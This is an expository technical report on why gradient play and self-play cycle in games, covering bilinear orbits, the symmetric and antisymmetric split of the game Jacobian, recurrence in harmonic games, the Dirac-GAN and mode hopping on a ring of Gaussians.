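# Cycling and non-transitivity in GAN training and self-play

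## Background: games between networks, and two ways of going in circles

Researchers usually train a neural network by lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Some methods instead train two or more networks against each other, so that each has its own loss, which depends on how the others currently behave. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial images or other data while a second learns to tell them apart from real ones. In self-play, an agent learns a game such as chess or Go by playing against copies of itself. Such training sometimes settles, but at other times the parameters or strategies keep returning close to where they were, and further training brings no lasting improvement.

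In this report, "cycling" means two different things, one involving gradients and the other strategies. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with ordinary training, which cannot go in circles if the steps are small.

### Why training on one loss does not circle

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For every setting x of the parameters the loss f(x) is one number, and lower is better. The gradient ∇f(x) collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way, again and again:

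x ← x − h ∇f(x)

where h is the step size, or learning rate.

With infinitely small steps, the chain rule is enough to show that this path never returns to an earlier point. In *Lectures on Optimization*, Chewi (2026) uses it to show that the loss changes along the path at the rate −‖∇f(x)‖², which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. A loss that keeps falling never repeats a value, so the path cannot revisit a setting of the parameters, because each setting has only one loss.

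Steps of finite size need one more assumption, that the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number β. A gradient step of size h then changes the loss by at most −h‖∇f(x)‖² + (βh²/2)‖∇f(x)‖². The first term is the decrease a linear loss would give, and the second is the most that curvature can add. If h is at most 1/β, the loss falls by at least (h/2)‖∇f(x)‖², and any h below 2/β still lowers it. If the loss is also bounded below, its total decrease is finite, so the gradient must shrink towards zero.

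Training real networks often breaks the assumption that steps are small enough. On the one-dimensional bowl ½Sx², gradient descent with step size h multiplies x by 1 − hS, so x flips sign and grows at every step once the curvature S exceeds 2/h. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, recounts the finding that gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to drive the largest curvature of a network's loss up to this threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe how the loss then rises over short stretches but falls over long ones. This wobble comes from the size of the steps and disappears in the limit of very small ones, while the circling in games remains.

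### Games, best responses and exploitability

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff once all of them have chosen. In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. The table shows the row player's payoff, and the column player receives the negative of that number.

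| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of the basic ("pure") strategies, for instance playing rock half the time and paper half the time. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions of a best response and a Nash equilibrium. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against the opponents' strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone.

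Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Rock then scores s − p on average, paper scores r − s, and scissors scores p − r. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the corresponding move beats the opponent's mixture on average. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, so when both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy.

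The value of a two-player zero-sum game is what a player earns on average when both play an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0. Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from safe, as the amount a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the opponent's value of the game. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, because paper beats it every round. Playing rock and paper half the time each has exploitability 1/2, because always playing paper wins half the rounds and ties the rest. Playing all three moves with equal probability has exploitability 0. Exploitability depends only on the worst-case opponent, so always playing rock has exploitability 1 even if most of the opponents it meets play scissors.

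When the players are neural networks, a strategy is a setting of the parameters, and it is more convenient to speak of losses than payoffs. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a differentiable game as a set of players who each have a smooth loss that depends on all the players' parameters, though each player controls only its own. Stacking the gradients of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters into one long vector gives the game vector field, and gradient play means following its negative. With one player, this is ordinary gradient descent. With more, the field is generally not the gradient of any single function, so no single quantity has to fall and the argument from the previous section does not apply. Each player's step would lower its loss if the other players' parameters stayed fixed, but they all update, and a step that lowers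 one player's loss can raise another's. The matrix of derivatives of the field, called the game Jacobian, determines how a particular game behaves near an equilibrium.

*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) cites an earlier result that every continuous dynamical system arises as gradient play in some differentiable game, so convergence cannot be guaranteed for all such games. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, a game between networks may not have a Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues work with a local version of the equilibrium, a point at which no player can lower its loss by slightly changing its own parameters.

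### GANs and self-play as games

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the GAN as a way to obtain a network that produces new examples resembling a given data set. The first network, the generator G, turns a vector of random noise z into a sample G(z), such as a picture of a face. The second, the discriminator D, takes a sample x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to counterfeiters and police. One formula holds both aims:

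min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real data in the first term and over noise in the second. V is high when the discriminator gives real samples scores near 1 and generated samples scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, so the two networks play a zero-sum game.

Against a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response at any point x is the density of real data at x divided by the sum of the real and generated densities at x. If both networks could represent any function, then at equilibrium the generator would reproduce the data distribution exactly, the discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere, and V would equal −log 4.

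Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, but they assumed that the discriminator attains its best response in every round and that the generated distribution itself can change freely. In practice, training alternates between one or a few steps on one network's parameters and a step on the other's. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out that the proof depends on convexity, which is lost when the updates act on parameters. Practitioners also often replace the generator's loss with one that gives stronger gradients early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects all generated samples. With that loss, the game is no longer zero-sum.

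In GAN research, a mode is a region where the data is dense. In a collection of handwritten digits, the sevens form one mode and the threes another. A good generator covers every mode in the right proportion, so one that produces only sevens has failed even if every seven is convincing.

Self-play comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. In a two-player game, the reward also depends on the opponent, and in self-play the opponents are copies of the agent. In the simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues call vanilla self-play, the opponent is always the latest copy. The agent trains until it beats that copy, then the new version becomes the opponent and the process repeats.

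Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this matters using the rating model common in chess, where the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength. Against a far weaker opponent, that chance is already near 1, so small changes to the agent barely affect it and the gradient nearly vanishes. They also point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its immediate predecessor will beat all the earlier ones too. If that holds, self-play produces steadily stronger agents.

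### Two kinds of cycle

The first kind of cycle is an orbit under gradient play. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives the smallest example, a game in which each player controls one number. One player changes x to lower the product xy, the other changes y to raise it, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose x starts positive and y starts at zero. The second player raises y because x is positive. Once y is positive, the first player lowers x, which eventually turns negative. The second player then lowers y, and once y is negative, the first player raises x again. The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium, and with infinitely small steps its distance from the equilibrium never changes. Orbits in larger games may not return exactly to their starting point, so *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* uses "cycle" for any run of play that stays bounded without converging.

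The second kind is a cycle of best responses. If self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with an agent that always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Each agent wins every game against its predecessor, but exploitability stays at 1. These strategies are called non-transitive because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors does not beat rock. The cycle does not depend on gradients or small steps, since each update replaces the whole strategy. Self-play of this kind never reaches the uniform mixture, which is the only strategy that cannot be exploited.

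The two are related, as rock-paper-scissors shows. When both players use mixed strategies and gradually shift probability towards whatever has been winning, one player's lean towards rock draws the other towards paper, which then draws the first towards scissors. Their strategies circle the uniform mixture, following the order in which the moves beat one another. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a general result for a family of such learning rules in continuous time. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every pure strategy, play from almost every starting point keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, and so does not converge. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to games in which the players adjust parameters and a nonlinear function hides the rock-paper-scissors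 structure, a setting closer to neural networks.

Non-transitivity differs from an orbit in part because it requires players that can swap sides. Without that symmetry, "A beats B" makes no sense, but training can still orbit. A generator never plays another generator, which is why Balduzzi and colleagues leave GANs out of their framework.

A small game also separates the two directly. Let one player choose x to lower, and the other choose y to raise, the function

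V(x, y) = ½x² + xy − ½y²

The equilibrium is again x = y = 0. Under gradient play with very small steps, x changes at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y, so the squared distance x² + y² shrinks at the rate 2(x² + y²) and the path spirals into the equilibrium. If the players instead take turns giving best responses, they cycle. The best reply to y is x = −y, and the best reply to x is y = x. Starting from x = 1, the replies are y = 1, x = −1, y = −1 and x = 1, and these four repeat forever. So even when gradient play converges in a game, successive best responses are not guaranteed to converge.

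## Why gradient steps in a game go round in circles

In the xy game, the first player changes x to lower the product xy, and the second changes y to raise it. With infinitely small steps, gradient play changes x at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is zero. Play therefore circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, completing a full turn every 2π units of time. In training on a single loss, by contrast, the loss must fall.

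### What finite steps do to the circle

A computer has to take steps of some finite size h. If both players step at the same moment, each reacting to the other's old value, the new values are

x_new = x − hy  and  y_new = y + hx

The sum of their squares is (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. The players complete a turn about every 63 steps, each turn is about 37% wider than the last, and after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold.

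Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) give the geometric reason in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. The exact path curves along the circle, while a finite step follows the tangent and so always lands outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the growth in distance from the equilibrium but don't stop it. With h = 0.01, covering the same length of time takes 10,000 steps and multiplies the distance by about 1.65. Because every step multiplies the distance by a factor above 1, no schedule of shrinking steps will bring the players closer to the equilibrium than they started.

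Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, look for the smooth path that the finite steps follow. For simultaneous steps in a zero-sum game, they find that this path is approximately the gradient play of a slightly different game, in which each player also lowers the size of its own gradient and raises the size of its opponent's. In the xy game, the second player's gradient has size |x|, so the extra term pushes x away from zero, and it pushes y away from zero in the same way. The result is the original rotation plus an outward push of h/2 times the current position, which matches the growth computed above.

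The outcome changes if the players take turns, with the second reacting to the first player's new x instead of the old one. The distance from the origin then varies, but x² + y² − hxy stays exactly the same from one round to the next. For any h below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse. With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0, the distance stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever. Bailey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of parameters when the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's parameters when the other's stay fixed. They also note that alternating steps amount to "leapfrogging", a method physicists use to compute planetary orbits because it approximately preserves energy over long times.

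This matters because GAN training mostly alternates, even though most of the theory treats simultaneous steps for ease of analysis (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*). Alternating also saves memory because it doesn't require storing the previous parameters. So the 145-fold blow-up is partly an artefact of simultaneous steps, which practitioners tend to avoid. Alternating steps still circle in the xy game, though, and never get any closer to the equilibrium.

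### Splitting the game Jacobian

For larger games, the game Jacobian takes the place of the hand calculations above. In the xy game, the two losses are xy and −xy, so the game vector field is v = (y, −x). The game Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of v, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The zeros on the diagonal mean neither player's loss has any curvature in that player's own parameter. The other two entries measure how each player's gradient changes when the other player moves.

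With a single loss, J is the Hessian, the ordinary matrix of second derivatives, and it is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. In a game, the entry in row x and column y comes from the first player's loss, while its mirror image comes from the second player's, so the two need not agree. Any square matrix is nevertheless the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part in exactly one way:

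J = S + A,  with S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, introduced this split as a way to sort games, and Letcher and colleagues developed it further. In a two-player zero-sum game it has a simple reading. Whatever one player's gradient gains from the interaction, the other's loses, so the whole interaction lands in A, and S contains nothing but each player's own curvature. Take the function from the end of the previous section, ½x² + xy − ½y², whose Jacobian has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its symmetric part is the identity matrix, which pulls play inwards, and its antisymmetric part is the Jacobian of the xy game, which turns it. The path is a spiral.

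A game with A = 0 everywhere is a potential game. Its Jacobian is symmetric, which makes the game vector field the gradient of one function φ that all the players lower together, perhaps without knowing it. Gradient play is then ordinary gradient descent on φ and cannot cycle. Potential games include some zero-sum games. If one player's loss is x² + y² and the other's is −(x² + y²), the losses cancel, yet neither player's gradient depends on what the other does, and the hidden function is x² − y². Nothing circles here. (Nothing converges either, since the second player's y runs off to infinity.)

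A game with S = 0 everywhere is a Hamiltonian game, after the equations of classical mechanics in which a system's total energy stays constant. The corresponding quantity in a game is H = ½‖v‖², half the squared length of the game vector field. Letcher and colleagues prove in a few lines that gradient play conserves it:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of H is Jᵀv, which equals Aᵀv when S = 0.
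2. Gradient play moves in the direction −v, so H changes at the rate −vᵀAᵀv.
3. The expression vᵀAᵀv is a single number and therefore equals its own transpose, vᵀAv.
4. Antisymmetry means that A = −Aᵀ, so this number also equals minus itself, and must be zero.

In the xy game H is ½(x² + y²), so conservation of H again keeps play on a circle. In general, the field keeps the same length along the whole path, so play that starts away from a stationary point can never settle at one, where the field is zero. The law also holds in some games that are not zero-sum. If one player lowers x(y − b) and the other lowers −(x − a)y, for fixed nonzero numbers a and b, the losses do not cancel, but the game is Hamiltonian and play circles the point (a, b).

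Most games are mixtures of the two types. The same calculation without the assumption S = 0 shows that H changes at the rate −vᵀSv, because the antisymmetric part drops out. In continuous time, then, A by itself never changes the field's length, and any progress towards a stationary point has to come from S. In a game like xy, S is zero, so the players' losses don't pull them towards the stationary point.

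### Eigenvalues and the size of the steps

Close to a stationary point, where v = 0, the Jacobian is nearly constant and its eigenvalues determine how play moves. An eigenvalue is a number that describes how a matrix stretches or turns certain directions, and it can be complex, a + bi, if the matrix is not symmetric. Under gradient play with very small steps, the corresponding part of the displacement from the stationary point scales as e^(−at) and turns through b radians per unit of time. Play is therefore attracted to the point when a is positive, repelled when a is negative, and rotates when b is nonzero. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, so play near an equilibrium of a potential game does not rotate. The Jacobian of the xy game is antisymmetric and, like all such matrices, has only imaginary eigenvalues, in this case i and −i, so play rotates without attraction.

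For simultaneous steps of size h, attraction has to outpace the outward drift that rotation causes. Each step multiplies the relevant part of the displacement by 1 − h(a + bi), and the square of this factor's size is (1 − ha)² + h²b². It is below 1 exactly when

h < 2a / (a² + b²)

*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) derives this bound in an equivalent form. Its players maximise, so its attracting eigenvalues have negative real parts. If a = 0.1 and there is no rotation, any step below 20 works. If the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 5i, the limit drops to about 0.008, which is 2,500 times smaller. The attraction is equally strong in both cases, but a step of 10 reaches the equilibrium at once in the first, while even the best step size in the second needs about 3,500 steps to halve the distance. If a = 0, no step size works, as in the xy game.

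So a run that seems to cycle may be converging very slowly, or diverging because its steps are slightly too large. Taking turns helps here too. The function 0.05x² + 5xy − 0.05y² has the eigenvalues 0.1 ± 5i. With h = 0.1, simultaneous steps diverge, while alternating steps shrink the distance to the equilibrium by about 1% per round on average and halve it in roughly 70 rounds. Rosca and colleagues also show a case where simultaneous steps diverge and alternating steps of the same size converge.

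Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove a general version for games in which each player's loss is curved upwards in that player's own parameters. Let κ be the largest curvature or interaction strength divided by the smallest curvature of any player's loss in its own parameters. Near the equilibrium, the number of steps needed is proportional to κ² for simultaneous play and to κ for alternating play. Alternating play therefore removes much of the slowdown caused by rotation, provided there is some attraction to the equilibrium.

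### Where play settles, and where no player wants to move

Gradient play can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. Convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the whole matrix J, including the terms that describe how each player reacts to the other's changes. The test for a local Nash equilibrium covers changes by one player at a time, so it uses only the diagonal blocks of J.

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* constructs a whole family of zero-sum games in which the two come apart.

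 In one member of the family that this 2018 paper describes, the first player lowers and the second raises

f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + ½y²

The Jacobian has rows (2, 2) and (−2, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 0.5 ± 1.3i. Both real parts are positive, so play that starts near the origin spirals into it. But with x fixed at 0, the second player is trying to raise ½y², which is lowest at y = 0, so any move would be an improvement. The second player stays there because of the first player's reaction. When y rises, x falls, which reverses the second player's gradient and pulls y back.

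The opposite case needs players whose interests overlap. Suppose both players minimize ½x² + 2xy + ½y². The origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium because either player would increase the loss by moving alone. But the Hessian of this loss has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The shared loss falls if x rises and y falls by the same amount, and gradient play follows this direction away from the equilibrium.

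In two-player zero-sum games, this second failure is nearly impossible. If both players' own curvatures are strictly positive at a stationary point, S is positive definite, so every eigenvalue has a positive real part and the point is attracting. The exceptions are equilibria with no curvature in some direction, such as the origin of the xy game. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, reach a matching conclusion for small finite steps. Under mild assumptions, the stable points of gradient play include all the local min-max solutions and, in some games, other points too.

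Papers define "stable" differently, which makes these results easy to misread. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues required S to have no negative eigenvalues throughout a neighbourhood of the point, which makes every stable point a local Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues required this only at the point itself, which no longer guarantees a local Nash equilibrium. Both definitions count the origin of the xy game as stable, although play only circles it. Here, a stable stationary point is one that nearby play returns to.

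Unequal learning rates can remove some of the unwanted points. In the example with f, the origin starts to repel once the second player learns more than twice as fast as the first. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) recounts a general result. As the ratio of the learning rates grows without limit, the only stable points left are those that make sense as equilibria of a game in which one player commits first and the other responds.

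Gradient play may also have no stationary point to settle at, since it can reproduce any smooth dynamical system. Each variable in the system is assigned to its own player, and integrating the variable's rate of change gives that player's loss. The Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, becomes a two-player game whose players converge to a cycle. The Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos, becomes a three-player game. Neither game is zero-sum. Unlike the circles of the xy game, the Van der Pol cycle attracts play from both inside and outside.

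### Circling in games with finitely many moves

In rock-paper-scissors the players adjust probabilities instead of unrestricted numbers. Game theorists usually model learning in such games with a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each pure strategy would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture with the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty, called the regulariser, which is smaller when probability is spread over several strategies.

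The best-known member of the family uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a mixture is, for the penalty. In continuous time it yields the replicator dynamics, which biologists also use to describe how the shares of competing types in a population change:

rate of change of p_a = p_a × (payoff of a − average payoff)

Here p_a is the probability of pure strategy a, and the average is over the player's current mixture. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper then earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. A player who currently mixes all three equally averages 0, so its probability of playing paper grows at 25% per unit of time, its probability of playing scissors shrinks at the same rate, and its probability of playing rock momentarily does not change.

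When two such learners play each other, they conserve a quantity, much as the players of the xy game do. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the player's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors the three payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of one player's three logarithms changes at −3 times that player's average payoff. The opponent's average payoff is the negative of this player's, so the two sums change by opposite amounts and the product of all six probabilities stays constant. That product is largest at the equilibrium, where both players play all three strategies equally often, so play that starts anywhere else cannot reach it. No probability can fall to zero either, because the product would then be zero.

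A bounded trajectory need not return to where it started, so *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* also uses preservation of volume to prove its recurrence theorem. A player's payoffs depend on what its opponent does and not on its own mixture, so in the space of running totals (more exactly, of differences between them) the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero, as in the xy game. A small cloud of starting points may therefore stretch and bend in that space, but its volume stays the same. Because the cloud moves within a bounded region, it must eventually overlap places where it has already been. Tracing an overlap back in time shows that some points have returned to the original cloud. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that in such systems almost every starting point comes back arbitrarily close to itself infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

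A fully mixed equilibrium is one that uses every pure strategy. If the game has none, the players gradually abandon the strategies that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

The players' average strategies over the run do converge. A player's regret is the difference between the payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight and the payoff the player actually received. Under these rules, regret per unit of time falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, the received payoffs cancel when the two players' regrets per unit of time are added, so the sum exactly equals the combined exploitability of their average strategies. The averages therefore approach equilibrium while the last iterate keeps circling, and low regret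 does not show that the players have stopped moving.

Finite steps destroy the recurrence, just as they destroy the circular orbit. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, analyze Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. With a quadratic penalty and simultaneous steps of size η, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η². At η = 0.1, players who start 0.05 away reach the edge of the range of strategies after about 30 steps. After that, they cycle through best responses forever. Both kinds of cycle therefore occur in this game, since the gradient rule first orbits the equilibrium and later switches between pure strategies.

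Legacci and colleagues also study how far beyond zero-sum games the recurrence extends, using a split that resembles J = S + A. By an earlier theorem, every finite game is the sum of a potential game, in which interests align, and a harmonic game, in which they conflict. A game is harmonic if one can give every pure strategy a positive weight so that, at each combination of moves, the weighted gains and losses from all possible switches by single players add up to zero. In Matching Pennies, for example, the loser of a round would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. All two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium are harmonic, but harmonic games can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum.

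*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proved that the replicator dynamics are recurrent in harmonic games and conjectured the same for every follow-the-regularised-leader rule. Legacci and colleagues proved the conjecture later that year. For finite steps, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the plain rule moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate when the harmonic game consists of separate two-player games between pairs of players, whereas "optimistic" variants, which use recent payoffs to predict the next ones, converge.

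*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that recurrence in harmonic games also disappears when there is any random noise, however small, in the payoffs that the players observe. Play then drifts towards the boundary, where the players give some of their strategies almost no probability. Networks learn from random samples of data or games and take steps of finite size, so the perfectly repeating orbit is an idealisation of what they do. Neither the noise nor the finite steps bring the plain learning rule any closer to a fully mixed equilibrium.

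## Rotation and mode hopping in generative adversarial networks

A GAN with a single parameter in each network is enough to reproduce the circular orbits of the xy game. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) built one in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* and called it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.

### The Dirac-GAN

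Every real data point is the number 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, a straight line through the origin with slope ψ, and a positive score marks the point as generated. The generator changes θ to lower, and the discriminator changes ψ to raise, the function

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0),  with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The first term comes from the generated point and the second from the real data. The second term is constant because a line through the origin always equals 0 at 0.

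With very small steps, gradient play changes θ at the rate −ψf′(ψθ) and ψ at the rate θf′(ψθ). These are the rates of the xy game multiplied by a common positive factor, which changes only the speed. So θ² + ψ² stays constant, and play circles the only equilibrium, θ = ψ = 0. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian there are ±f′(0)i, which have no real part, so the equilibrium does not attract play. For this f, f′(0) = 1/2, so a turn close to the equilibrium takes 4π (about 12.6) units of time.

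Suppose the data point is at 0, the generator starts at θ = 1, and the discriminator starts as a flat line. The discriminator tilts to give higher scores to points on the right, and the generator moves left to lower its own score. The line gets steeper as long as the generated point is to the right of the data, so the slope is largest when the generator reaches 0. Both points then score 0 whatever the slope, so nothing flattens the line, and the slope pushes the generator past the data. The discriminator then begins to flatten, and by the time it is flat the generator has reached −1. The same process then happens in mirror image.

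The usual adjustments don't help much. As in the xy game, simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate, and alternating steps circle it without getting closer. Training the discriminator faster doesn't help either, because for any θ other than 0 a steeper line is always better for the discriminator, so it has no best response to converge to.

Mescheder and colleagues find that the non-saturating loss, the generator loss most practitioners use, makes the Dirac-GAN converge in continuous time, but extremely slowly. Close to the equilibrium, the squared distance r² shrinks at an average rate of r⁴/8. Halving a distance of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,400 units of time, or 190 turns around the equilibrium. With simultaneous steps of size h, the outward drift cancels this inward pull at a distance of roughly √(2h), so for h = 0.01, play ends up circling at a distance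 of about 0.14.

A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score and limits how steeply the score may change. On this example f(t) becomes t, which gives exactly the xy game with ψ confined to a range such as −1 to 1. The best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so it jumps as the generator crosses the data. Gradient steps can't keep up with this jump because the discriminator's gradient is θ, which is tiny near the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the generator at 0.01, each step changes the slope by 0.001, so the discriminator would need 2,000 steps to go from −1 to 1. One generator step at full slope moves θ by 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the WGAN generally fails to converge here if the learning rate and the number of discriminator steps per generator step are both fixed, as they usually are in practice.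 It does converge if the discriminator trains to its optimum before each generator step.

### When the data lie on a thin surface

The Dirac-GAN seems to contradict an earlier theorem. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that under certain conditions GAN training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. They consider an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every real point the score 0. A discriminator that gives every point the same score also gives every generator the same loss, so the generator's loss has no curvature in its own parameters there, and any attraction toward the equilibrium has to come from the discriminator.

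The curvature of the discriminator's objective depends on how much a change in its parameters alters its scores on real data. If every change alters some of those scores, then any departure from zero lowers the discriminator's objective, and gradient play moves the scores back towards zero. Because the two players interact, this also draws the generator back towards equilibrium. The theorem requires f to curve downwards at 0 and all generators close to the equilibrium to cover the same region as the data.

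The Dirac-GAN does not meet the second requirement, because its generator leaves the data as soon as θ moves. It also has no curvature, since changing ψ never changes the score at 0. A WGAN does not meet the first requirement for any data, because its f is a straight line. Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate this with data spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the original GAN converges but the WGAN orbits.

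The attraction toward the equilibrium grows gradually as the data spread out from a single point. Mescheder and colleagues blur the real and generated points of the Dirac-GAN with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. With the original f, the real part of the eigenvalues becomes σ²/4 as long as σ is below √2. At σ = 0.1 this is 0.0025, so play circles the equilibrium about 22 times before halving its distance from it, and simultaneous steps larger than 0.02 diverge. Such a game converges in theory but looks like cycling in practice. In *Dynamics of Fourier Modes in Torus Generative Adversarial Networks*, González-Prieto, Mozo and colleagues (2022) found that the converging paths are also slow spirals close to closed orbits in another GAN with one parameter per network, which learns an exponential distribution.

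Images are probably nearer to the thin end of this range. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost every such list looks like noise. Researchers therefore think that natural images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Real images constrain the discriminator's scores on that surface, but not how steeply the scores change at right angles to it. Even if the generator reproduces the data exactly, training does not make a flexible enough discriminator become flat in those directions. Its slope then pushes the generator off the surface, just as it pushes the Dirac-GAN's generator past 0.

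The argument holds only if the surface is thin and the discriminator is flexible. If the discriminator can't change its slope off the surface without also changing its scores on the surface, the curvature returns, along with some attraction.

### Mode hopping on a ring of clusters

Mode hopping involves much larger movements than an orbit close to an equilibrium. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a small GAN on points from eight Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. The generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept cycling through them. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues saw much the same on a ring of radius 1, where the generator was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps of simultaneous training.

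Metz and colleagues explain the hopping by the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator, which is to put all its output on the one point that looks most real, so every generator step is a partial collapse towards that point. The discriminator responds by lowering the point's score, another point becomes the most convincing, and the generator moves there. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors. The comparison fits well because a generator that commits to one cluster is like a player who commits to rock, and one that covers all eight in the right proportions is like a player who uses the mixed equilibrium strategy. Mode hopping is therefore more like a cycle of best responses than like the small orbits of the Dirac-GAN, even though gradient steps produce it.

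For the same reason, eigenvalues at the equilibrium can't fully explain the hopping. *The Numerics of GANs* reports that most eigenvalues lie close to the imaginary axis near the equilibrium of the ring game. But that measurement comes from a run that converged using consensus optimisation, a corrected method. The run that hopped between modes was never near that equilibrium.

Metz and colleagues' remedy is to let the generator take the discriminator's reaction into account. Each update of an unrolled GAN goes as follows:

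1. Starting from the current discriminator, simulate K training steps against the current generator.
2. Compute the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator, and differentiate through all K steps, so that the gradient includes how the discriminator would have reacted to a different generator.
3. Update the generator with this gradient, discard the simulated discriminator, and give the real one a single ordinary step.

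With K = 0 this is ordinary GAN training. With K = 10 the generator quickly spread over the ring and converged to all eight clusters. The method also helped a recurrent network that draws handwritten digits one column at a time. With ordinary training the network cycled through digit-like blobs, while with 20 simulated steps it appeared to cover the whole range of digits. The computation per update grows in proportion to K.

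On the ring, differentiating through the simulated steps made a difference only when the discriminator lagged behind. Otherwise, training became stable at three simulated steps with or without it. With five generator updates for every discriminator update, training needed five simulated steps with differentiation and ten without. Metz and colleagues also tried training the generator against several past discriminators at once. This didn't visibly improve stability, and spacing the stored discriminators further apart made training less stable.

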